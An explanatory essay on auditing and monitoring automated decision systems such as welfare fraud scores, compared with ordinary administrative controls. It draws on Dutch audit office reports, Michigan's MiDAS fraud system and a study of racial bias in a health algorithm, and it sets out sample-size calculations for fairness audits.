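# Outside oversight of automated decision systems, compared with ordinary administrative control

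## What there is to check in an automated decision, and who could check it

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking or classification makes or shapes a decision about a person. Banks use such systems to judge loan applications, employers to sort job applicants, courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. Some systems act without any human step, while in others an official or employee sees the output and then decides. According to Krafft, Zweig and König in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, these systems all use clearly defined instructions to turn information about a person into a single value, which then informs what happens to that person.

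In an expert system, people write the rules in advance as a detailed decision tree. In a machine-learning system, a learning algorithm derives the rules from past cases with recorded results (the "ground truth"), and a second, usually simple algorithm applies them to new cases. On this account, the core of a machine-learning system is the learning method and the rules it yields, and a person who sees only the finished score can see neither.

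### A benefits agency buys a score

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year and has enough investigators to look into 5,000 of them. A software company sells it a fraud score for each claim, and the agency investigates the 5,000 claims with the highest scores.

The supplier is the software company that built the score from records of old investigations, some of which ended in a finding of fraud. The agency is the operator, since it decides what to buy and what its staff do with the result. An official opens each selected file, asks for bank statements or an interview, and decides whether to stop the payments. The claimant is the person whose payments could be stopped. Outsiders, such as a journalist, a university researcher or a disability charity, work for neither the agency nor the supplier and may not have been invited to examine the system.

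Real agencies do this on a far larger scale. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays more than 23 million people, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), and paid out £290.8 billion in 2024-25. One of its models looks for fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a department spokesperson as saying "real people always make the final call", and estimates that about 2,300 claims a year, less than 0.2% of applications, are rejected after the model correctly flags them. Readers cannot tell from that figure alone how many genuine claimants the model also flagged.

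There are two things to check in the invented agency. One is how it makes its decisions: the old records, the design of the score, the testing, and what the official does with the file. The other is the results: how many of the 5,000 had done nothing wrong, who they were, and what happened to them.

### What the claimant cannot see

Economists and political scientists have a standard model of delegation. A principal relies on an agent to carry out a task, as a business relies on its managers or a parliament relies on its bureaucracy. The agent has its own interests and knows more about the work than the principal does, and it can use that advantage to serve itself. Agency loss is the gap between what the agent does and what it would do if it met the principal's legitimate expectations.

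In the benefits example, the obvious principal is the agency, which pays for a score and wants it to work. Krafft and colleagues instead treat the claimant as the principal. They call her an "external principal" because she never hired anyone or delegated anything, but the decision affects her welfare and her rights, which gives her grounds to hold the agent to some standard. She can expect the agency not to select her because of her ethnic origin, though not that every decision will be favourable.

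The other side consists of the software and the people who commission, design and run it. Krafft and colleagues call the software itself the agent, for simplicity and partly because learning systems can acquire rules that nobody anticipated. This shorthand is a problem when discussing oversight, because nobody can hold a score responsible for a decision, and somebody at the supplier or the agency chose what the score should predict.

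One of the three gaps the model distinguishes in a principal's knowledge is hidden qualities, which are traits of the agent that the principal cannot observe. The agency's score may be poor, so that most of the 5,000 investigations find nothing, which Krafft and colleagues compare to incompetence. It may also be good at a task the claimant would object to. If the supplier tuned it to find the largest recoverable sums, investigators would spend their time on honest mistakes in large claims. Or the score may have a fault that nobody intended. If past investigators concentrated on one neighbourhood, the records contain more proven fraud from there, and a score built on those records sends the next investigators back to the same place.

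With hidden knowledge, the claimant sees the decision but lacks the information to judge it. She receives a letter opening an investigation but does not know that two changes of address and a missed rent payment raised her score. She therefore cannot explain that the bank caused the missed payment, or object that moving house is weak evidence of fraud. The agency may also hold records about her from other public bodies without her knowing.

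Hidden action is conduct that a principal could uncover only with great difficulty or expense, which leaves the agent some freedom to choose how much effort to make. Krafft and colleagues apply the term to the software, because it runs unobtrusively at a speed and scale that no claimant can follow, and may change as it learns. The people around the software can also choose how much effort to make. The supplier can skip a retest after an update. The official can spend two minutes on a file or an hour, and the claimant gets the same letter either way.

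Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, use the same model with the public as principal. Its agents are the people who design and operate the systems, in private firms as well as public bodies, because anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give lenders and employers duties toward the public. Among other distortions, they expect agents to invest too much in avoiding errors that people will notice and blame on them, and too little in avoiding other errors. This closely fits the benefits agency, since a large fraud it missed is more likely to reach the newspapers than a pointless investigation. In their view, buying software doesn't remove the temptation, because discretion moves from the official to whoever designs or procures the system.

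The choice of principal matters. The public wants the agency both to catch fraud and to leave honest people alone, so a checker acting for the public might accept many fruitless investigations in order to catch fraud. The claimants being investigated may disagree. The two accounts agree on the information gap itself.

### Why she cannot do the checking herself

Krafft and colleagues think the burden of checking can hardly rest on the individual. Checking takes time and expertise, and some faults do not show in any single case. Suppose the agency investigates 2,000 of the 25,000 claimants born abroad (8%) and 3,000 of the other 75,000 (4%). Each person under investigation sees only her own letter, which does not show this difference. An explanation of her score might help her correct a wrong entry in her file, but it would not tell her whether anyone had looked for the difference. She also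 cannot switch to another agency, whereas people who dislike a search engine can use a different one, and the threat of losing them disciplines the provider to some extent.

Checking is also harder because suppliers treat their designs as trade secrets and agencies fear that people who know the rules will game them. Krafft and colleagues accept both as valid reasons for withholding certain information from the public. Cofone and Strandburg are more suspicious, because an operator hiding a bad system will give the same reasons as an operator with a good one. They argue that error rates should be disclosed anyway, as a trigger for closer scrutiny, because such figures neither expose a design nor help anyone cheat. This argument is persuasive in the benefits agency's case, since a fraudster can't make use of the share of investigations that found nothing.

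Even organised groups make slow progress. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* recounts an investigation that the British legal campaign group began in 2021 with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. They wanted to challenge an algorithm that they believed unfairly targeted people on disability benefits, but first they had to find out how it worked. The findings Foxglove lists after three years begin with the basic facts that the algorithm gives each claimant a risk score and that the case then goes to human agents for further review.

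Somebody therefore has to check on the claimant's behalf. Krafft and colleagues compare this to consumer protection, where regulators act for customers, and expect regulators to need help from other bodies. But whoever does the checking is another agent whose diligence the claimant cannot observe. Cofone and Strandburg assume that disclosure to a public oversight body leads to accountability, and concede that ensuring it does is a complex problem of its own.

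### Audits, monitoring and the three parties

Shareholders faced a similar difficulty in the nineteenth century. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces modern financial auditing to their need to hold the professional managers of large industrial companies accountable. It dates the start of modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required directors to issue audited financial statements to investors.

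An audit is a bounded examination, which *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines as an evaluation of performance relative to expected behaviour. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), adds that someone must define the requirements before the audit. If the agency's contract demands that at least half of the selected claims prove fraudulent, an auditor can test that, but an auditor asked whether the score is "fair" first needs a definition of fairness.

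Audits also run for a finite time with finite resources, so they rely on samples, according to ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). Monitoring is the same kind of check kept up over time. An agency is monitoring if it counts its fruitless investigations every month, whereas a single commissioned study of last year's cases is an audit. Terminology varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" for continuing evaluation aimed at improvement and associates "audit" with more retrospective and punitive evaluation. Mökander notes that social scientists use "audit study" for a field experiment, such as answering job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés under different names.

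By convention, there are three kinds of audit, according to who performs them. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty, typically the buyer, examines the system or hires someone to do so. In a third-party audit, the examiner is neither supplier nor buyer and presents itself as independent of both. Raji and colleagues write "ostensibly independent", and their example is a non-profit that Facebook itself engaged. External oversight is a separate idea, meaning scrutiny by people with no employment or contractual tie to the organisation under examination. These terms apply to the supplier's fraud score as follows.

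| Who examines the score | Kind of audit | External oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's staff, or a consultant under the supplier's control | First-party | No |
| The agency, or a firm that the agency hires | Second-party | No |
| A certification body that the supplier pays | Third-party | No, because of the contract |
| A regulator | Third-party | Yes |
| A journalist, researcher or charity acting uninvited | By convention, not an audit | Yes |

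The type of audit depends on what is being examined. The agency conducts a second-party audit when it tests the supplier's software, but it audits itself when it reviews its own officials' decisions to stop payments. In both cases, the claimant has reason to question the conduct of the organisation doing the checking.

Many writers use the terms more loosely, and the differences are large enough to mislead a buyer or a court. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) apply "second-party" to contractors of the company under audit, whereas ISO counts a consultant whom the provider controls as first-party. ISO's own documents classify regulators inconsistently. ISO/IEC 17000 counts those that protect consumers and the public interest as second parties, because they represent users, while ISO's 2026 auditing guidelines count regulatory authorities as third parties.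 Those guidelines also use "external" for both second- and third-party audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) extends "external audit" to recognised audit firms, researchers and civil society, so the term covers both paid auditors and uninvited critics.

The company pymetrics, which makes software for screening job candidates, engaged outside researchers to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. It then marketed the result as a "third-party audit". According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, many members of the research community protested in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* classes the work as second-party. Under ISO/IEC 17000, it would be first-party to the extent that pymetrics controlled it. Since one study could carry any of the three labels, readers can judge how far to trust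 it only if they know who paid for it, who controlled it and who wrote it.

Independent scrutiny of any kind is scarce. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no external, independent auditor. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) reports comparatively few independent evaluations of the systems that public bodies actually use in employment and welfare, despite much research on the subject.

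### The controls that already exist

Public agencies had ways of controlling officials long before they bought software. Under hierarchical supervision, a manager directs an official's work and can correct it. In internal quality review, other staff recheck decisions. In the American food-assistance programme SNAP, for example, an experienced colleague can check a caseworker's decision before the benefits go out (*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, 2026). On appeal, a more senior official or a tribunal considers the claimant's case again. An ombudsman investigates complaints about how a public body has treated someone. Courts decide whether a decision, or the law behind it, is lawful. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against the legislation for SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to privacy (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Digital welfare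 fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, 2021). Legislatures question ministers and draw on the work of public audit offices. Britain's National Audit Office, for example, considers the amount of fraud and error each year when it audits the accounts of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, *Fraud and error in the benefit system*).

This leaves three questions for the benefits agency, and for a bank or an employer with a similar system. Should a checker examine how the 5,000 claims are selected, what the investigations lead to, or both? Who should check, given that the supplier, the agency, a paid auditor, a regulator and an uninvited researcher differ in what they can see and whom they answer to? And would any of this checking improve on the supervisors, reviewers, appeal bodies and courts that already oversee the official who opens the file?

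## Process monitoring: checking how decisions are made

Process monitoring means repeatedly checking, while a system is in use, how an organisation makes its decisions. It covers data, design choices, testing, records, access rights and the steps people take. At the benefits agency, someone doing this might check every quarter which version of the fraud score is running, who last changed it, what data it uses, and whether officials read a file before they stop a payment. They could do this without knowing how any investigation turned out.

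Explaining a single decision is a much smaller job than checking the process behind it. An agency might accurately tell a claimant that two changes of address raised her score, even though it had no legal right to use her housing records. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems often begin outside the model, in its purpose or its designers' assumptions, and that an account of the model's workings will miss them. They point to English administrative law, under which public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but judges still review their decisions by examining how officials made them.

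Publishing the source code is of limited help. In a machine-learning system, the code may be a standard learning method that anyone can download, while the rules come from the supplier's data. The code also does not show who can log in to the database or how long an official spends on a file.

An impact assessment is a forecast of a system's risks, usually made before launch. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one in some cases, such as when an organisation evaluates people extensively and the resulting decisions significantly affect them. Cobbe and colleagues treat it as one of many documents that a later reviewer should be able to read. They also want organisations to record what happens once the system is running, because daily practice tends to differ from manuals and specifications.

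### Checking the objective or the whole process

Krafft and colleagues distinguish between checking a system's goal and checking the whole process behind the system. In the first, which they call objective-based accountability, a checker establishes which goal the software serves and how well it does so. She can test the software for particular properties, inspect the statistical model and the training data, and calculate whether a different measure of quality would have given better results. If the supplier promised a score that predicts proven fraud, this check could reveal that the score actually ranks claims by how much money the agency could recover. Krafft and colleagues consider such a check hardly possible for human officials, because their real motives stay hidden.

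Process accountability also requires someone to explain and justify how decisions are made, under threat of sanctions. The checker traces where the training data came from and where errors could have entered. She examines whether the developers' own evaluation was sound and which settings they chose for the learning procedure. The most demanding check is to trace and reproduce an individual output. This may be fairly easy for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, if the data is available. It can be much harder for a neural network, which stores what it has learned in a form that people can't easily read.

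Krafft and colleagues reserve the full process check for the riskiest systems they would permit, because it takes the most effort. In their scheme, risk rises with the harm a decision could do and with how far the system could depart from what people can legitimately expect of it. They assign recruitment software to the objective check. They assign software that looks for breast cancer in scans to the full process check, since a mistake can lead to an untreated tumour or a needless mastectomy. The benefits agency's system probably needs the full check too, because a family can lose its home if a payment is stopped, and the claimant cannot take her claim elsewhere.

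Even the full check, as described, focuses on data, evaluation and learning method. It doesn't include the official who opens the file, although she may decide whether to stop the payments.

### From the contract to the official's desk

Cobbe and colleagues call a decision process "reviewable" if the organisation keeps the records others need to examine it at four stages, namely commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The idea comes from administrative law, under which judges mostly ask whether an official decided properly rather than whether the decision was right. The official must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, rely on accurate facts, avoid even the appearance of bias, and not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. Cobbe and colleagues propose examining private companies' decisions with the same breadth, but not holding the companies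 to these public-law standards. They did not test the framework on a working system, but it gives a checker a sensible order in which to proceed.

She would start with commissioning, which covers the system's purpose and legal basis. The records include the system's aim and justification, minutes of the meetings that approved it, any impact assessment and what the organisation did in response, and the contract. At the benefits agency, she would look for the law that allows it to score claimants and to use their housing records to do so, and for a contract clause requiring the supplier to submit to audits. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because a third party owned the system and intellectual property rights protected it.

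Model building begins with the training data. A checker needs to know who collected it and why, what the developers discarded, and how they filled gaps. The agency's supplier trained its scoring model on old investigations, so the checker would ask how investigators chose those cases.

The choice of target comes next. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they use a stand-in, as when a school system treats grade averages as a measure of student success. "Fraud" in the supplier's data might mean "payments stopped after an investigation". Cobbe and colleagues want developers to record which stand-in they chose and why.

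Test records should include the results, the data behind them and the definition of success. The definition matters because a system can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another. This happened with an American model for predicting reoffending, and for mathematical reasons no such model can in practice meet both of the definitions in dispute. Recording the definition at least allows critics to challenge it.

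Once the system is in use, the checker examines version changes, access rights and logs. If the supplier updated the score in March and kept no version history, nobody can establish which version led to an investigation in February. Access records show who could read or alter the system and its data. Logs should record the inputs and outputs for each case, with times and any unusual events.

The human step needs its own records, including what appeared on the official's screen, what training she had, and what she did next. If the agency's logs showed that officials stopped payments in nearly every high-scoring case within two minutes of opening the file, the rule against handing over a decision would become relevant, regardless of the manual's instructions on human judgement. The remaining records cover how the agency informed the claimant, whether a colleague rechecked the decision, what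 earlier audits found, and whether anyone acted on those findings.

Cobbe and colleagues argue against keeping every possible record, because checkers would struggle to find what they need and the files would threaten the privacy of people who may already be vulnerable. But incomplete records can mislead checkers about where a problem lies. The researchers recommend keeping only information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will read it, which may mean keeping different records for a regulator and a court. This is sound advice but hard to follow, since an organisation must guess years ahead what a court will want to see.

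### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's public audit office, has inspected live systems in much this way. The framework in its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) covers governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls such as access and back-ups, and ethics. The government had no set of basic requirements of its own.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied the framework to nine algorithms in use, each at a different organisation. Three met all the basic requirements and six did not.

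| Organisation | What the algorithm is for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Deciding whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matching traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checking that benefit payments are in order | Met all requirements |
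| Police | Forecasting where and when incidents are likely | Failed: no check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checking whether a foreign national is already registered | Failed: responsibilities not agreed with the contractor |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assessing passport photographs | Failed: responsibilities not agreed with the contractor, quality not verifiable |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Deciding on COVID-19 support for businesses | Failed: weak IT controls |
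| Benefits department of the tax administration | Awarding housing benefit | Failed: weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assessing state pension applications | Failed: weak IT controls |

The most common fault, found in six of the nine organisations, was not knowing which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Someone without authority could therefore have corrupted or leaked them. The two organisations that had outsourced development and management had not agreed with their contractors who was responsible for what. One of them, the National Office for Identity Data, could not check for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly, and the Court thought this could lead to discrimination.

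The auditors chose the nine algorithms partly for their risk and their impact on citizens, so the results don't show that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient. The findings also concern exposure to harm rather than actual harm, since an agency that can't list who has access to its database may never have had a leak.

The Netherlands Court of Audit recommended written agreements with suppliers and continuing checks that suppliers follow them, effective IT controls, and regular checks for bias during design and use. The state secretary for digitisation promised to work on the shortcomings, but the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with her intentions. It also warned that abandoning an algorithm has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications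 for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### What the Court has published since

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports a survey of 70 organisations. According to the full Dutch version, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, all of them replied, listing 433 AI systems, of which 120 were in use at the time. The organisations had not weighed risks against benefits for more than half their systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether performance met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register.

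The organisations supplied these answers themselves, and the Court noted that they have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. But about two thirds of the systems mainly serve internal work, such as transcribing speech, where a missing risk assessment matters less than it would for fraud scoring.

State secretary Szabó (2025) told parliament that the Court also examines three algorithms in each annual audit. One of the latest is iTrechter, a police system that searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that suggest crime. Officers on the motorways see the "hits" and choose which vehicles to follow up. The Algemene Rekenkamer tested iTrechter against 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly (*Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)*, 2026). A public prosecutor must approve each search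 profile before use, and no profile may run for more than a year.

But the police had never carried out the data protection impact assessment that the law requires for iTrechter. In answers to members of parliament, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the Court added that about half the profiles it examined lacked an explicit justification of why the personal data was necessary. The police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can occur when a profile targets behaviour that is more common in one group.

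A second 2026 audit concerned customs officers, who use thousands of risk profiles to choose shipments for inspection. The profiles are simple rules that do not learn from data, and they select goods rather than people, but the method resembles the benefits agency's. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) looked at several profiles for strategic goods, such as military equipment. Some had produced one hit or none in 2024. Customs had set up another incorrectly, so all but one of its hits came from the wrong profile. The remaining hit led to no finding.

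Customs had a written procedure for evaluating profiles against what inspectors found. But in the evaluations that the auditors saw, staff had mainly counted hits and inspections and had not looked at what the inspectors discovered. Customs therefore couldn't show that the profiles worked, even though it carried out 500 more inspections in 2024 than it had agreed to.

### Good records and wrong decisions

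A fully documented system can still be wrong. The benefits agency's supplier might keep every record that Cobbe and colleagues could ask for, including records that openly define "fraud" as "payments stopped after an investigation". But of the 10,000 old cases with that label, 4,000 might involve people who never answered the agency's letter, many because they were ill. The score would then learn to pick out people who don't answer letters. It would do well in testing, because the test uses the same label, and an objective check would confirm that it predicts what the supplier intended. Officials would follow the manual and stop the payments of anyone who fails to reply.

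Process monitoring has some use here, because a thoughtful checker might question the definition of fraud. But she still could not say how many honest people had lost their benefits. Someone would have to reopen a sample of cases to find out, which is outcome monitoring. The police were in a fairly similar position with iTrechter. They had most of the controls in place, but they did not track what happened after hits on the motorway team's profiles, so nobody could establish how many hits were followed up or proved useful.

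The accounting scholar Michael Power argues in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, auditors turned increasingly from the work itself to an organisation's own systems for controlling it. He calls this the "control of control". Organisations adapt by producing things that an auditor can check, such as written procedures, performance measures and signatures. In some, a compliance office produces the paperwork while everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff reshape their work around what they can document, at the expense of what they are there to do. A clean audit may then reassure the public while providing little evidence that the service is good.

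Parts of the Dutch experience fit this description. In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen explain that the Court's auditors use documents and interviews to rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then judge how much risk remains. As evidence of the audits' impact, they quote a colleague who saw "significant leaps" in organisations' documentation of their data processing. Power would ask whether the organisations also handled people's data better as a result. The paper also describes an organisation where a small team was trying to finish more than fifty data protection assessments, which must have left little time to examine the systems themselves.

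Still, the customs audit shows that auditors can resist the drift. The Court's auditors read the evaluations, saw that staff had counted the wrong things, and found a profile with the wrong settings. A checker who looked only for an evaluation procedure and completed evaluations would have found both, and might have been satisfied. Power's argument is best taken as a warning about what happens when checkers accept the existence of a control as proof that it works.

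Checkers who look only at results will miss faults that show only in the process. Suppose the benefits agency's score draws on medical records that the agency has no right to use. The score might be very accurate, perhaps more accurate than a lawful one, and no error rate would reveal the problem. The missing assessment for iTrechter is a fault of this kind, and so is a former contractor's working password, which doesn't affect any decision until somebody uses it.

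An unlawful selection rule may leave traces in the results, but they are hard to interpret. The Dutch education agency DUO used an algorithm to look for abuse of grants for students living away from home, and type of education was one of its risk criteria. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* reports that in November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had violated the GDPR. Figures on who was investigated could have shown that students on some courses came under suspicion more often than others, but somebody had to read the criteria to learn that the agency had included type of education and to ask what justified it.

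## Outcome monitoring: measuring what the decisions do

Outcome monitoring means repeatedly measuring what an organisation decides and how its decisions affect people. At the benefits agency, a monitor would count how many of the 5,000 investigations found fraud, compare groups of claimants, and follow up the people whose payments stopped. She could do most of this without seeing how the score was designed.

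### Scores, decisions and consequences

The monitor can measure the scores, the decisions officials make after opening the files, or the later effects on claimants, and the results may differ. At the agency, 2,000 of the 5,000 claimants with the highest scores (40%) were born abroad. Suppose officials then stop payments to 600 of those 2,000 and to 600 of the other 3,000. Foreign-born claimants make up half of those who lose payments. Either the officials were harsher with them or their files contained more evidence of fraud, and the count alone doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how many of the 1,200 fell behind with their rent, or won their benefits back six months later.

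The agency can fairly hold its supplier responsible for the quality of the scores. A claimant cares more about the decision and its consequences, which also depend on the agency's staff.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The simplest comparison between groups is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer whose software advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

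Under long-standing US federal guidelines on employee selection, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The women in the example are exactly at this threshold, and would fall below it if the software advanced one fewer of them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces workplace discrimination law, has described the rule as "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination.

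The rule may soon lose even that status. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading of Title VII", the federal law against employment discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines but had not yet issued a final rule. Final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Other agencies could keep their own interpretations, and monitors can still calculate the ratio whatever the rule's legal status.

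The impact ratio can mislead when selection is a burden. The benefits agency investigates 8% of foreign-born claimants and 4% of the others, which gives the others an impact ratio of 0.5. But a monitor who counts the people not investigated would compare 92% with 96% and get a ratio of 0.96, which looks close to equal. Because the ratio can hide the fact that foreign-born claimants are twice as likely to be investigated, a monitor should publish the rates along with it.

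### How many people a monitor needs

If the employer had considered only ten men and ten women, selecting five men and four women would also give a ratio of 0.8. That ratio would show almost nothing, because one different decision would close the gap. The benefits agency can count all 100,000 of its claims, but an outsider may have to recruit volunteers or pay for test queries. The outsider therefore needs to know in advance how many are enough.

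Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, provide a formula. For two groups of equal size, and with no gap treated as tolerable, it simplifies to:

**People per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which finds a gap one time in twenty when none exists. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a gap of the assumed size four times in five.

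For rates of 50% and 40%, the term in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01. Dividing the first by the second gives 49, and multiplying that by 7.85 gives 385 people per group. MRC CBU's table, *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, gives 389. This small discrepancy hardly matters because Singh and colleagues advise treating any such number as a rough approximation.

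| Selection rates | Impact ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.8 | 385 |
| 8% and 4% | 0.5 | 550 |
| 5% and 4% | 0.8 | 6,743 |

Distinguishing a 5% rate from a 4% rate requires a sample more than 17 times as large as distinguishing 50% from 40%, although the impact ratio is the same. An outsider can therefore check for group differences far more easily in a common event, such as an invitation to interview, than in a rare one, such as a fraud investigation.

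Monitors need a larger sample when the regulator tolerates a small gap between groups. If the regulator allows a difference of up to five percentage points, the monitor has to subtract those five points from the difference before squaring it. Showing that a gap of ten points exceeds the limit then takes about 1,540 people per group.

Comparing error rates usually takes more data too, because each rate is calculated from only some of the people in a sample. To compare how often the agency investigates honest claimants in each group, a monitor must first establish who is honest and leave out everyone else. In a test on a model that predicts income, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to compare true positive rates (the share of high earners that the model identifies) as to compare selection rates.

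The formula also assumes a random sample. Four hundred claimants who contacted a charity after a bad experience are not a random sample, and recruiting four hundred more in the same way wouldn't remove the bias.

Auditors can sometimes need fewer cases if they stop as soon as the evidence is clear. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes a hypothetical auditor who submits applicants' profiles to a credit-approval system one at a time. After each answer, she calculates whether the results so far fit better with a gap within the regulator's tolerance or with a larger one. She stops when one explanation fits much better or when she has used up her queries.

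In the researchers' experiments on benchmark datasets, the auditor often ran out of queries before reaching an answer when the true gap was close to the tolerance. Seeing the system's numerical scores as well as its yes-or-no decisions saved many queries in some settings, but helped little in these close cases. The researchers describe their stopping thresholds as working values, not exact guarantees. A regulator who sets a limit of five points should expect inconclusive audits for many systems with a gap of four or six points.

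### Deciding old cases again

A system can be equally bad for every group, so a gap between groups doesn't show how many decisions were wrong. A monitor can estimate the error rate with a re-decision sample, a random sample of past cases that qualified people decide again, preferably without knowing the original decision. American states already re-review a sample of their food-aid decisions.

Michigan's experience with unemployment benefits shows what such a sample can reveal. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud, and often no staff member took part in the decision. People lost tax refunds and part of their wages, and had to pay penalties (WKAR, 2017). The state also criminally charged some of them, and later dropped the charges against 186 people.

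After criticism, the state reopened the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong in 93% of the first batch. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gave the counts as 20,965 out of 22,427.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The computer may have referred a different kind of case to investigators, so the lower reversal rate doesn't prove that they halved the errors.

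According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the mistake concerned wages. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report on cases with some staff involvement, links 72% of the reversals to averaged quarterly wages. Averaging would make someone who earned $5,200 in January and then lost her job appear to have earned $400 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the weeks when she claimed benefits.

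Michigan reviewed every unappealed finding rather than a random sample, and its early figure shows the risk of relying on whichever cases come first. If the whole first batch belongs to the 40,195 computer-only findings, reviewers reversed only about 74% of the rest. A random sample would have avoided this problem with little work. If the true reversal rate were 85%, 400 randomly chosen cases would normally give an estimate within 3.5 percentage points of it. The agency could have drawn that sample in early 2014, before most of the accusations.

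Appeals were no substitute. They resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from the period, about 7%. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency decisions that came before them, including decisions that weren't about fraud. Nobody could have worked out the 85% from that figure, because it covered only people who chose to appeal, and hearings often bring out facts that the agency never had.

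### Sicker patients with the same score

A re-decision sample tests decisions against an organisation's existing rules. Outcome data can also show that a system has the wrong goal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, used outcome data to identify such a case in American health care.

Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offered extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm did not use race. One study used the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

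The researchers compared each patient's score with their actual health in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

To show how this affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

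The supplier had built the algorithm to predict the cost of care and treated cost as a measure of illness. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, which makes it harder to reach a doctor, and distrust or discrimination during appointments.

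The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, the supplier's chosen target. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur $5,147 in costs and White patients $4,995. A monitor who tested the predictions only against that target would have found almost nothing wrong. The benefits agency's monitor would have the same problem if it relied on the supplier's definition of fraud.

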